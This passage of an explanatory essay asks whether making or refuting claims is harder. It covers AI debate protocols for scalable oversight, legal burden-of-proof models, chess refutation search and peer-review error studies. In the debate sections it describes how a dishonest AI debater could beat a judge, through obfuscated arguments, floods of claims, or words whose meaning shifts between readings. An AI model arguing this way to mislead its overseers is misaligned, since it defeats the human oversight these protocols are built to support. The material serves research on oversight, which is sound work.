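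Nobody had measured how common the hard cases are. Irving replied to Barnes that the experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a new protocol designed to prevent obfuscation, but Barnes did not think it solved the original examples.

### Cheap claims and expensive answers

A claimant can also win with simple claims if there are enough of them. Suppose each side has ten minutes, and a claim takes 15 seconds to make and a minute to answer. The claimant makes 40 claims, but the refuter has time to answer only ten. The judge is left with 30 unanswered claims, any of which might be easy to refute.

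The anthropologist Eugenie Scott named this tactic the Gish gallop in 1994, after Duane Gish, a creationist who overwhelmed biologists in public debates with more claims than they could answer. The claims in a gallop are independent, so refuting one leaves the other 39, whereas an obfuscated argument depends on every step and would fail if one were refuted. A judge can stop a gallop by making the claimant stake everything on one claim, but that would not expose an obfuscated argument, because almost any step the claimant picked would be true.

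The gallop works best when the judge counts an unanswered argument as conceded. This is the convention in policy debate, a competitive format in American schools and universities, where many debaters speak extremely fast to fit in more arguments. The convention is useful because it keeps judges from supplying their own answers and stops debaters from ignoring the other side's best points. The OpenAI team had a similar rule that the judge should treat an argument as correct if the refuter could not show a flaw in it. Barnes explained to Filan that the transcript of such a debate is convincing only if the judge assumes that the unchallenged answers were right.

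Brandolini's law is the best-known statement that refuting a claim takes more effort than making one. According to *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), a blog post that quotes Wikipedia, the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini formulated it in January 2013, just after reading Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and then watching Silvio Berlusconi and a journalist attack each other on a talk show. The law holds that refuting bullshit takes "an order of magnitude" more energy than producing it, but this factor of ten is a slogan and does not come from a measurement.

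The mathematics of debate provides better evidence, but it supports both sides. Li and colleagues prove a minimum number of judgements needed to find a flawed sub-claim when the only way to learn about one is to ask what a human judge would decide. That number multiplies with every level of the argument. If a claim depends on 50 papers and each of those depends on 50 more, with no room for error anywhere, finding the flaw takes about 2,500 judgements. The claimant can say that everything is in order without making any. On the other hand, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a proof that the honest side needs to do only slightly more work than the original task took, however much its opponent does, provided that people can judge every step and it is practical for the debaters to write out all the steps.

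Even when answering a claim takes more work than making it, refuters can exploit the difference too, as the stalling refuter does in Kovařík and Carey's model. Journals receive floods of papers that take far longer to review than to generate, but in the floods of false bug reports sent to software maintainers, the refuter is the one making claims that take little work.

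## The case that the rules of argument decide

A Gish gallop works only because the judge counts unanswered claims as conceded. If the judge ignored every claim without evidence, making forty such claims would gain the claimant nothing. The view that neither role has a built-in advantage starts from examples like this. Rules determine who has to search for a flaw, who has to answer, and who loses if nobody finds one, so changing the rules can shift the advantage to the other side.

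### Five facts and time for two

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2000) study a model small enough to work through by hand. A decision depends on five equally important facts, each as likely to favour the claimant as the refuter. The claimant should win if at least three facts favour it; otherwise the refuter should. Both sides know all five facts, but the judge knows none of them and has time to look at only two. Neither side can lie, and each can show only facts in its own favour. The facts have 32 equally likely combinations, and a good rule of argument leads to few wrong verdicts across them when both sides argue as well as they can.

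Suppose the claimant shows one fact and the refuter replies with another. Each side has then shown one fact, whichever side is right, so the judge can't decide by counting. If the judge accepts any reply as good enough, the refuter wins in 31 of 32 cases, losing only when it has no facts to show. If the judge accepts no reply, the claimant wins in 31 of 32 cases. Each rule produces 15 wrong verdicts, but refuting looks easy under the first rule and hopeless under the second.

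Better rules exist. If the judge listens only to the claimant and accepts any two favourable facts, ten verdicts are wrong, one for each case in which exactly two facts favour the claimant. The judge does better by dividing the facts into a group of three (1, 2 and 3) and a pair (4 and 5), and requiring two favourable facts from the same group. A claimant with three favourable facts always has two in one group, so the claimant never loses wrongly, and wins wrongly in only four cases. No rule for a single speaker leads to fewer than four mistakes. When both sides must speak at the same time, the minimum is five, counting a toss-up as half a mistake.

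The minimum falls to three when the sides speak in turn. One rule that achieves it lists which replies count:

| Fact the claimant shows | Replies that win | Replies that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3, 4 or 5 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 | 1 or 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1, 2 or 5 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 | 1 or 3 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 | 2 or 3 |

The claimant wrongly wins when only facts 1 and 2 favour it or when only facts 3 and 4 do, and wrongly loses when only facts 1, 3 and 5 favour it.

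Under this rule, the strength of a reply depends on what it answers. Suppose the claimant shows fact 1 and the refuter replies with fact 3. Facts 2 and 3 matter equally, but the reply fails because a refuter who had fact 2 would have used it. The judge can therefore infer that fact 2 favours the claimant. That gives the claimant two facts to the refuter's one, and a majority in three of the four possible combinations of the remaining facts. Fact 1 would also fail as a reply to fact 3. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every rule with only three mistakes includes a pair like this, in which neither fact answers the other.

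People seem to judge replies this way without training. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine arguing about which of two television channels was better. The opponent had cited an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes, and the students could reply with an equally good report on Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69% thought Wednesday's was the stronger reply. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, they asked students a similar question about musicians in a band, and about 66% preferred to answer praise of one player by criticising the player standing next to him. A reply about somebody further along sounds like an admission that the players in between were good.

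These surveys of intuitions are small, and real debates have no table of permitted replies. Consider facts about five cities, two of them in the Far East, when speakers can state a rule using only that distinction. The best such rule is to answer a Far Eastern city with the other one, and any other city with another from outside the region. This leads to seven mistakes. Letting one side speak alone and requiring it to name two cities from the same group leads to only four. So if the rules have to be simple, hearing the refuter can leave the judge worse off.

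A different kind of rule removes all the mistakes. The claimant names three facts that it says are in its favour, without showing any of them, and the refuter wins only by showing that one of the three is not in the claimant's favour. The judge looks at one fact at most. The claimant can assert more than the judge has time to check because the refuter chooses which fact the judge checks. This works here because the refuter knows every fact. The AI protocols described below use the same idea.

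### What a side's silence tells the judge

In most disputes the judge can't be sure how much either side knows. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, considers an arbitrator who must decide how much a defendant owes a plaintiff, using only the evidence that the two choose to submit. If the arbitrator knew that a party had relevant evidence, he could treat its silence as an admission. But a party may be silent because it has no evidence, so both sides can hide facts that would hurt them. Shin works out how the arbitrator's rule should depend on how well informed each side is.

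An example shows why this matters for the burden of proof. Suppose one document would settle a dispute and is equally likely to favour either side. The defendant has a 90% chance of having it and the plaintiff a 30% chance, and each will show it if it helps their case. The chance that nobody produces it is 10% if it favours the defendant and 70% if it favours the plaintiff. When no document appears, the judge should therefore side with the plaintiff, so the better-informed defendant bears the burden of proof. This rule gives the wrong verdict in 5% of disputes, compared with 35% if the plaintiff bore the burden.

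A judge who investigated alone would lose this information. If the judge had a 60% chance of finding the document, the average of the two parties' chances, he or she would have to guess in 40% of disputes and would get 20% of all disputes wrong. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, proves more generally that hearing two opposed parties is better than investigating alone, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. The advantage comes from placing the burden of proof well, which lets the arbitrator learn from contests that look inconclusive.

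If a refuter studies a plan and finds no flaw, that is evidence for the plan only to the extent that the refuter would have found a flaw if there were one. In an obfuscated argument, neither side knows where the flaw is, so the judge learns almost nothing from the refuter's failure to point to it. Moving the burden of proof changes who loses, but it can't give the judge knowledge that neither side has.

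The burden of proof also affects how much evidence people present. Demougin and Fluet (2007), in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, give the example of a patient who sues a doctor for negligence with only limited evidence. If the court will find against a doctor who offers nothing in reply, doctors with good records will produce them. A doctor who stays silent is then probably negligent, so the court is right to find against them. But if the court will treat the patient's evidence as insufficient by itself, no doctor has a reason to pay for a reply. Silence is then only weak evidence of negligence, so the court is right to reject the claim. Both practices are consistent with finding for whichever side is more likely to be right.

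Higher courts or legislators can choose between the two by telling judges where the burden lies. Demougin and Fluet also show that a judge can get the better result without such instructions, by announcing during the hearing how they will rule if nobody adds evidence. A manager does something similar by saying on Monday that a launch will go ahead on Friday unless somebody shows a problem. Perhaps no burden rule is best in general. Sobel's *Disclosure of evidence and resolution of disputes* (1985) compared such rules in a model where presenting proof is costly, and the results were ambiguous.

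### Cross-examination

Researchers designing AI debates have more freedom than courts because they can write the rules from scratch and copy the debaters. Barnes and colleagues, the OpenAI team that ran the physics debates, did both. They noticed that honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack the other side's argument than when they built their own. They therefore had both sides present a case at the same time and then object to each other's, so that neither side was limited to refuting.

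Cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of its opponent, dealt with the shifting meanings of words such as "the iceberg". In the general form of this trick, a claimant argues that X is true and that X implies Y, but X has two readings. One is true but does not imply Y, and the other implies Y but is false. Whichever step the refuter attacks, the claimant can defend it by switching to the reading that supports it.

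To prevent this, the refuter asks several copies of the claimant, saved before the attack, what X means. If they agree, the refuter attacks the step that fails on that reading. If they disagree, the refuter shows the judge two contradictory answers. The judge doesn't see the questioning, so it takes up none of the judge's attention until the refuter quotes an answer. The claimant has to settle the details of its argument at the start, and the refuter has to find the question that exposes the problem.

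With all-powerful debaters, this rule extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and that most researchers believe is larger. NEXP includes problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that may be exponentially long, too long for a judge to read. Debate can still use such a certificate without the claimant writing it out, because the copies must answer questions about any part of it consistently and the judge sees only the few parts in dispute. Cross-examination doesn't expose an obfuscated argument, because the claimant making it can commit to every step without knowing which one is wrong.

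### Doubly-efficient debate

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids obfuscated arguments by requiring the claimant to write out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. The refuter then names one step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The method resembles checking a computation gate by gate, except that some steps are human judgements, such as whether a study has a serious flaw.

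The name refers to the limits on both the honest debater's work and the judge's. The honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than the length of the original task, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow at all. A refuter can find a wrong step by going through every step, because each one is simple enough to check.

The protocol covers every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time with access to human judgements. It also covers problems for which the claimant can propose a solution with an argument that a person could check, given enough time. It doesn't cover an expert's correct hunch, or any other answer for which nobody can write out the full reasoning. For a large software change, the claimant would have to explain in advance how and why every part of the code works.

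People's judgements differ, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask about probabilities. Suppose the claimant is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study because 75% of people would call it flawed. If the refuter disputes that figure, the judge polls a sample of people, and the claimant wins if the result is close enough to 75%.

The size of the sample depends on how much the argument magnifies small errors in individual judgements. An argument that takes an average hardly magnifies them, but one that depends on whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even can be reversed by a single wrong answer. Doubling the maximum effect of errors on the conclusion makes the required sample about four times as large. Even for an argument that doesn't magnify errors at all, the constants in the paper imply roughly 20 million judgements about the one disputed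 step. That number is impractical, although the theorem guarantees that it won't grow with the length of the argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the claimant has to find the error but doesn't have to write everything out. It splits its claim into sub-claims, and the refuter estimates how likely each is to be true. The claimant then picks a sub-claim and says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen sub-claim until it is small enough for a person to judge. The claimant's reward grows with the error in the estimates, provided it named the direction correctly.

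Suppose a false claim rests on ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The refuter gives each a 90% chance of being true. The claimant can only guess which estimate to dispute and will probably pick a true sub-claim, for which the refuter was off by only ten percentage points. If the same thing happens at the next level, the refuter will be off by about one point. The claimant therefore earns almost nothing, whereas it would probably have won in the original form of debate.

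A dishonest refuter can try the same thing against a true claim. Even if all ten sub-claims are true, it can say that one must be false and give each a 90% chance of being true. The claimant can only reply that each estimate is slightly too low. The protocol therefore works for a true claim only if the claimant has a stable argument, in which small doubts about the sub-claims can't add up to a large doubt about the whole.

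The protocol covers yes-or-no questions whose correct answer has a proof that can be checked with the help of human judgements. The claimant must also be able to answer every sub-claim and find at least one stable way of splitting the question. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original definition of stability that had affected the main theorem.

The refuter's work grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims at each step, so the claimant can use only a few at a time. The guarantee holds on average over many questions and may fail on a particular one. The proof shows only that a good refuter of moderate size exists. Its construction uses the true answers, so training would have to find such a refuter some other way.

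### The sensitivity protocol

Li and colleagues introduced a simpler protocol in 2026 that covers the same class of problems. The two sides agree beforehand how sub-claims will settle a claim, for example by majority, and how sensitive an argument may be. The debate then goes as follows:

1. The claimant splits its claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true.
2. The refuter calculates how easily errors in the sub-claims would overturn the claim. If the argument is more sensitive than the limit allows, the claimant loses at once.
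3. Otherwise the refuter picks one sub-claim at random, and the claimant has to split that one in the same way.
4. After an agreed number of levels, the judge decides whether the claimant was right about the last sub-claim.

In the earlier example, the claimant argues that most papers on a topic support a conclusion, and might say that two-thirds of them do. If the claim that most do is false, no more than half of the papers support the conclusion. The claimant must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of those it counted in favour. Checking one of the counted papers at random will therefore find one that doesn't support the conclusion at least a quarter of the time.

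If the claimant counts only 50 papers out of 99, the refuter can win by showing that the argument is too sensitive, and no longer has to look for the one bad paper that would overturn the majority.

The exact measure is called fractional block sensitivity. Each sub-claim gets a weight, chosen so that any set of errors that would overturn the claim has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of these weights. If the claimant counts 66 papers out of 99, it takes 17 errors to overturn the majority. Each of the 66 papers therefore needs a weight of 1/17, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9.

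| Papers counted in favour, out of 99 | Errors needed to overturn the majority | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 65 | 16 | 4.1 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 |

The refuter picks a sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If the main claim is false, the claimant's errors are enough to overturn it, so their weights add up to at least 1. If the weights of all the sub-claims total 4, the refuter has at least a one in four chance of picking an error. The refuter can do this without knowing which sub-claims are false, but it does need to understand the argument's structure.

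Suppose the argument has three levels, with 99 sub-claims at each split and a sensitivity of at most 4. At each level, the refuter has at least a one in four chance of continuing to follow an error, so one run of the debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim. About 190 runs give a 95% chance of exposing it. Each run ends with at most one human judgement, so the judge decides about 190 small questions, whereas checking everything would require 99³, or 970,299. If the sensitivity were 50 at every level, the same confidence would take about 374,000 runs.

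An honest claimant who can answer every sub-claim and stay within the limit wins every run, whatever the refuter does. If the claim is false, an honest refuter will almost certainly expose it given enough runs, regardless of the claimant's strategy. Both guarantees hold for each individual question, unlike those of prover-estimator debate.

They also assume that the judge is never wrong about the final sub-claims. If the judge mistakenly rejected one true sub-claim in a hundred, an honest claimant would have about an 85% chance of losing at least once over 190 runs. Anyone using the protocol with human judges would need a way to recheck a verdict before letting it defeat the whole claim.

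### Why better rules cannot remove the search

Li and colleagues prove a minimum number of judgements that applies to any set of rules, so no other rules could do much better for an argument of the same sensitivity. If the sensitivity is at least 4 at each of three levels, being right 95% of the time takes at least 58 judgements, compared with about 190 for their protocol.

In the proof, the refuter and judge work together and can see the whole argument, but they can learn whether a final sub-claim is true only by asking what a person would decide. Li and colleagues show that with few questions, at least one set of sub-claims that could overturn the result always gets very little attention. If the claimant's errors are all in that set, the refuter and judge will probably ask about none of them. They will then get exactly the same answers as for a true claim, so they can't tell the false claim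 from a true one.

The minimum covers the refuter's questions as well as the judge's. Doubly-efficient debate can reduce the judge's share to a single judgement, but then the refuter has to go through every final sub-claim. The rules can therefore move the search from one side to the other and determine who loses if nobody completes it, but they can't remove it. A refuter who could recognise false sub-claims without asking anyone would not be bound by the minimum, and Li and colleagues leave open whether debate can make use of such an ability.

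A judge may not need a refuter when an argument is robust enough. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) proves that a judge can rely on spot-checking a single claimant's answers if the conclusion would still hold with a small share of them wrong. The smaller that share, the more checks the judge needs. The paper also cites a proof that no method of this kind works for every argument. If the conclusion depends on every answer being right, the judge may have to check them all. A refuter is therefore most useful when the argument is fragile, but only if the refuter can find the flaw.

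### True claims that the claimant cannot defend

The sensitivity protocol protects the judge from fragile arguments by rejecting all of them, including the sound ones. With a limit of 4, a claimant who has 66 good papers out of 99 can defend the claim that most are good, but one who has 65 loses without the refuter finding anything wrong, even though the claim is true in both cases. The claimant can still win with a sturdier argument for the same conclusion, but some true claims have none.

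Prover-estimator debate has the same drawback, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that it is unavoidable, because the protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the argument is unstable. Both protocols reject such arguments, so the claimant bears the burden of proof. Raising the limit would let more true claims through, but with three levels, a limit of 20 would take about 24,000 runs to give the same confidence.

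The claim that all twenty valves in a plant work has a sensitivity of 20, because one broken valve makes it false. If the plant needs only fifteen working valves, six must fail before it stops, and the claim that it will run has a sensitivity of about 3.3. An engineer who must defend a plan under this rule therefore has a good reason to include spare parts.

A mathematical proof can't be made sturdier this way, because one wrong step usually ruins it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean, where a computer can check every step, and debate only the parts that rest on uncertain evidence. Their suggestion wouldn't cover plans that a single good reply can defeat and no computer can fully check.

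## Chess analysis and the cost of finding a refutation

The argument for AI debate works only if a refuter as able as the claimant can find the flaw in a false claim. The physics debates at OpenAI suggested that the refuter often can't. Chess is a cleaner test because both players see the whole board and computers can now check many of the claims strong players have made about particular positions.

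### Refuting one plan and refuting every plan

Suppose White claims to have a plan that leaves Black lost after three moves by each side. Each player has about 30 legal moves at every turn. The plan has to cover every reply Black might make, so it consists of one first move, 30 second moves (one for each reply to the first) and 900 third moves. Black also moves three times, so the game can follow 30³, or 27,000, lines.

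To refute this plan, Black may have to search all 27,000 lines but has to show the judge only one in which Black is not lost. The plan already fixes White's moves, so White can't change them in reply. The judge plays through six half-moves (three by each player) and looks at the final position.

To refute the broader claim that White has some winning plan, Black needs a single set of answers that works against everything White might try. One line isn't enough, and White has 30⁹³¹ possible plans, too many for Black to refute one by one. White has 30 choices at each of three turns, so Black must be ready to defend these answers in 27,000 lines. Black is now the one making a claim, and White can refute it with one line.

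The two tasks are the same size here only because each side moves three times. If the claim is about five half-moves, with White moving first and last, White's plan has to cover only 900 lines, while Black's answers still have to cover 27,000.

### How good guesses shorten the search

With 30 legal moves a turn, a computer that examined every line of six half-moves would reach 30⁶, or 729 million, final positions. Moore and Knuth (1975), in *An analysis of alpha-beta pruning*, worked out the fewest it could examine and still establish the starting position's exact value. It needs only one plan for White that guarantees at least that value and one for Black that allows no more. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls these two plans together the critical tree, or proof tree. Each plan has 30³, or 27,000, lines, and they share the one line in which both sides play their best moves, so the total is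 53,999. For *w* legal moves a turn and *d* half-moves, the formula is *w*^⌈*d*/2⌉ + *w*^⌊*d*/2⌋ − 1, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

That is one position in 13,500, but a program can reach this minimum only by guessing well which moves to try first. The standard method, alpha-beta search, stops examining a move as soon as it finds one reply that refutes it. If one reply to a White move wins the queen, the program can skip the other 29. It examines the minimum of 53,999 positions if it always tries the best move first, but may have to examine all 729 million if it always tries the best move last.

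Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, tested three tournament programs, for chess, checkers and Othello, on 20 positions each. When a program found a refuting reply, it was the first one tried more than 90% of the time, except near the ends of the lines searched, where the rate was about 90% for chess and checkers and 75% for Othello. The programs guessed this well mainly by running a shallower search first and starting the next one with the best moves it had found.

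Plaat and colleagues measured the minimum work needed to confirm the best move when the right moves are already known. They let a program search normally, stored the best move in each position, then repeated the search with those moves as a guide. By this kind of measure, the four chess programs whose results they cite did between 1.2 and 2.2 times as much work to find the best move as they would have needed to confirm it.

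Deep searches are still hard despite this low ratio. With 30 legal moves in each position, looking two half-moves further multiplies even the minimum by about 30. A program that stops after six half-moves will miss a refutation that appears on the eighth, and so will an opponent searching to the same depth.

A refutation by a series of checks is easier to confirm than a quiet move that gains a small advantage, because checks leave the opponent few legal replies and so far fewer lines to examine. Plaat and colleagues point out that programs usually stop at the first refutation they find, even when another would need a smaller proof. A refuter whose judge has limited attention has good reason to keep looking for one with a shorter proof.

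People have to dismiss many more moves on a guess than programs do. A player who considers three replies at each turn has 27 lines to search instead of 27,000, but will miss a refutation that starts with any other reply.

### Kasparov against Topalov, 1999

On January 20, 1999, Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played White against Veselin Topalov in the Dutch village of Wijk aan Zee. On move 24 Kasparov offered a rook for a pawn. A rook is usually worth about five pawns, so the move would probably lose unless it gained something large. Topalov thought for about 15 minutes and took the rook.

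He took it with a pawn that had been shielding his king. Kasparov immediately offered his other rook, which Topalov could not take without being checkmated, and then chased the black king across the board to White's back row. Topalov resigned on move 44. Many players consider the game the best ever played.

Topalov could have ignored the rook and moved his king from a7 to b6. The pawn would have stayed in place as a shield, and the king would have attacked a white knight. In *My Best Chess Game* (1999), Kasparov writes that this move "destroys everything". White's best answer is to retreat the knight. The players then exchange queens, the attack is over, and White is equal at best. *Throwback Thursday* (Colodro, 2021) reports that computer programs also rate the king move as Black's best.

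The king move refutes the claim that the rook sacrifice wins by force, but not the narrower claim that the sacrifice was White's best move. Topalov accepts the narrower claim: he told Doggers (2024), in *25 Years Ago, Kasparov-Topalov Was Played In Wijk Aan Zee*, that White would have been worse without the sacrifice.

Kasparov had not seen the king move when he gave up the rook. He noticed it while pacing the hall, just after he had worked out how he would win if Topalov took the rook. He then prayed that Topalov would take it. Kasparov, the claimant, had found the flaw in his own plan while Topalov, the refuter, was still thinking, and he had a strong reason to keep quiet about it.

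Topalov may not have overlooked the king move. He told Doggers that he "had the simple move", and he shows the position to students as an example of a bad practical choice. According to Kasparov, Topalov said after the game that he was tired and had expected White to force a draw by repeating moves. He had seen the main idea of the attack but didn't believe White would play on while a rook down. He may therefore have misjudged a reply he knew about, and a longer search for other replies would not have corrected that mistake.

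The next day Topalov suggested another defence, a rook move on move 30, which seemed to refute the combination. Kasparov couldn't find an answer and was so preoccupied that he played the opening of his next game badly. After that round a player named Ligterinck showed him a win that depended on a quiet bishop move. Ligterinck then found a surprising defence to his own idea, and Kasparov's notes give a winning answer to that defence. A judge who had stopped listening after Topalov's suggestion would have rejected a sound attack.

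Kasparov doubted that he could have found all of this during the game. He also observed that computers had shortened the wait for a verdict on a combination from months or years to days or weeks.

### What masters do differently

People often test their ideas in ways that cannot expose a mistake. In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, participants had to find the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. Many guessed "even numbers going up in twos" and tested this with examples such as 10-12-14. The real rule was any ascending numbers, so their examples fitted, and they confidently announced the wrong rule. Trying 3-5-7 would have shown them their mistake.

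In *Chess Masters' Hypothesis Testing*, Cowley and Byrne (2004) asked whether strong chess players do better. They recruited 20 members of the Irish Chess Union. The experts had an average rating of 2240, and the "experienced novices" averaged 1509. (An absolute beginner has a rating of about 1000, and the world champion's is above 2800.) Each player had three minutes to choose a move in each of six positions while thinking aloud. Three positions came from real games and offered both sides equal chances. The other three were random arrangements of pieces.

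Afterwards the players said whether each line they had considered would turn out well, badly or neither. Cowley and Byrne compared five masters, including one grandmaster, with five novices picked at random, using only the three positions from real games. The chess program Fritz 8 evaluated the position at the end of each line. Cowley and Byrne counted a line as a falsification if the player and the program agreed that it was bad for the player.

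| Average number of lines per player | Masters | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Player and program both judged the line bad | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Player and program agreed that it was good or neutral | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Player judged it good, program judged it bad | 1.6 | 2.6 |

The masters also chose better moves. On average, the program rated the masters about a third of a pawn ahead after their chosen moves and the novices 1.2 pawns behind. Cowley and Byrne conclude that masters can falsify their own plans and that expertise may make this easier.

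The conclusion rests on very little data. The averages in the first row correspond to 16 lines from the masters and six from the novices. The reported p-value of 0.039 comes from a one-sided test, which assumes that any difference will favour the masters. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Fritz could score only the lines in which the player had named every move, about half of the total.

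ChessBase's *The science of chess* (2004) reported that novices were more likely to convince themselves that bad moves would work. The third row shows a difference in that direction, but Cowley and Byrne say it was not statistically reliable.

The second row shows that the masters' advantage was just as large for lines that turned out well or neutral, so they may simply have judged positions more accurately, without making any special effort to refute themselves. An older study by Adriaan de Groot, recounted in Cowley (2016), *Chess Masters’ Hypothesis Testing in Games of Dynamic Equilibrium*, supports this explanation. He found that players from club level to grandmaster considered about the same number of moves and looked equally far ahead, but the masters were much better at remembering positions they had seen for a few seconds. Their knowledge probably leads them to consider the right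 moves early, much as good move ordering does for a program.

Either way, the experiment compares strong players with weak ones, each examining their own plan. It is modest evidence that skill helps people recognise a refutation, but it doesn't test whether a refuter can expose a claimant of equal skill.

### What computers found in composed studies

Endgame studies provide much better evidence, because there are tens of thousands of them and many have exact answers. An endgame study is a composed position with few pieces, in which White is supposed to have exactly one way to win or, in some studies, to draw. The composer is a claimant, and enthusiasts called cook hunters look for faults, or "cooks".

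Endgame tables settle many of these disputes. To make one, a computer starts from every possible checkmate with a given set of pieces and works backwards to find the result of every position with best play. In *Data-mining chess databases*, Bleicher, Haworth and van der Heijden (2010) checked a collection of 76,132 studies against tables for positions with up to six pieces, including kings and pawns. The main solution reached such a position in 45,392 studies. The tables contradicted the composer's claim at some point in 3,068 of these (6.8%), about half of which had no previously reported fault.

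The same team had already checked an earlier edition of the collection and separated the composers' mistakes from copying errors in the database. *Endgame Table Testing of Studies* (van der Heijden, Bleicher and Haworth, 2010) reports the results for studies in which White should win, and a companion article by van der Heijden and colleagues covers those in which White should draw.

| White should | Studies checked | Contradicted by the tables | Copying errors | Composers' faults | New faults |
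|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 24,669 | 1,479 | 163 | 1,316 (5.3%) | 662 |
| Draw | 15,387 | 1,503 | 154 | 1,349 (8.8%) | 545 |

Human refuters, many of them helped by computers, had therefore already found about 55% of the 2,665 faults. The other 45% went unnoticed until a computer checked every study it could. Some of these studies may have been so obscure that nobody had tried to refute them, so we can't tell from these figures how often a determined refuter would have failed. The count of faults is also a minimum for the composers' errors, because it leaves out studies with a second solution and because the tables didn't cover the earlier part of a solution, when more pieces were on the board.

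Some of the missed refutations needed hardly any search. In a 1947 study by V. Villani, a black pawn reaches the far side of the board, where it must become a queen, rook, bishop or knight. In Villani's solution, the pawn becomes a knight and White wins. Bleicher and colleagues found that Black draws by choosing any of the other three pieces.

Error rates also varied greatly between claimants. Van der Heijden and colleagues mention a 2006 book in which 153 of the 176 studies seem to be incorrect, and a recent competition in which one cook hunter found faults in eight of the 22 award-winning studies. The judge's approval was evidently no guarantee that anyone had checked the solutions thoroughly.

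Other faults could not be found with the tools of the time. In 2006 Siegfried Hornecker and two fellow composers won a prize for a study that they had checked with three computers. They had examined the alternative first move that later turned out to win, but they chose the wrong continuation two moves later and concluded that it only drew. Van der Heijden found the right continuation in January 2017. In *Many cooks spoil the study* (2021), Hornecker writes that neither people nor chess programs could have found part of the refutation in 2006. An expert he consulted said that by 2021 a fast computer could solve the vast majority of studies in seconds or minutes. The exceptions included studies with very long solutions or blocked positions.

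Refutations can be wrong too. Van der Heijden and colleagues report that newer programs have sometimes overturned a fault that older ones had found in a study, so the study appeared correct after all. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases* describes a refutation that larger tables later refuted. Through most of a normal game, there are more pieces on the board than the tables cover, and a program's verdict is a strong estimate that a later program may reverse.

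### When the opponent misses the mistake

Bleicher and colleagues also checked ordinary games. Unlike composers, players in these games face an opponent with an obvious reason to punish their mistakes. Of about 4.5 million games, 266,236 reached a position with six pieces or fewer. In 87.5% of those games, neither player made a move from then on that changed what the result would be with best play.

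In about 31,500 games, at least one player made such a mistake. In 8,771 of them, or 28%, both players did, and their mistakes cancelled out exactly. Across the whole set, players also missed 1,914 checkmates in one move, which anybody could find by trying every legal move.

The games include players of all levels, at least one of them under ten years old, and opponents were sometimes unevenly matched. Many players were probably also short of time. Still, the result shows how often people with full information and a strong incentive can fail to exploit a mistake, even with very few pieces left on the board.

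### Why chess suits refuters

Refuters in chess have advantages that are rare elsewhere. The rules determine every possible reply, so a refuter who has tried all 30 legal moves knows there are no others. A company planning to cut its prices has no such list of what its competitors might do. A chess game also ends in a win, a draw or a loss, whereas the company could respond to falling profits by saying its real aim was to gain customers.

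Checking also takes little effort. A judge who doubts the king move in Topalov's game can put the position into a free program and get a reliable opinion almost at once. The judge doesn't have to understand why the move works, just as with the Jacobian counterexample. A weak player who has no program and must choose between the advice of honest and lying experts is much worse off.

Even in chess, a judge who wants to understand the answer may not be able to. Tables now cover every ending with up to seven pieces. According to Lichess, a free chess website, they also cover a type of position that makes up about half of the eight-piece endings in practical games. *Eight-piece tablebases* describes one position in which the winning side needs exactly 400 moves. A computer can confirm each move, but humans can't understand the solution. A program that plays at a superhuman level can also have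 weaknesses, as successful attacks on Go programs have shown.

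## Peer review and the time reviewers have

In peer review, the authors are the claimants, the reviewers are the refuters, and the judge is the journal editor who decides whether to publish. A refuter in chess can try every legal reply and use a computer to check whether one of them works. A reviewer can do neither, because there is no complete list of the ways an experiment can go wrong, and the reviewer usually sees only the authors' account of it.

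### Trials with planted errors

Medical journals have tested their reviewers by sending them papers with deliberate mistakes. In 1998 William Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* an invented report of a migraine drug trial. Of those who replied, 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. A similar trial at the *BMJ* in the same period found that neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports helped them find more weaknesses.

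In a larger *BMJ* trial, reviewers received three papers over several months, each describing a real randomised trial. The researchers had added nine major and five minor errors to each paper. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) gives the number of errors reviewers found in each.

| Trial | Reviewers | Major errors planted | Average found |
|---|---|---|---|
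| *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, 1998 | 203 | 10 | about 3.4 |
| *BMJ*, 1998 | 221 | 8 | 2 |
| *BMJ*, 2008 report, first paper | 607 at the start | 9 | 2.58 |
| Second paper | fewer | 9 | 2.71 |
| Third paper | fewer | 9 | 3.0 |

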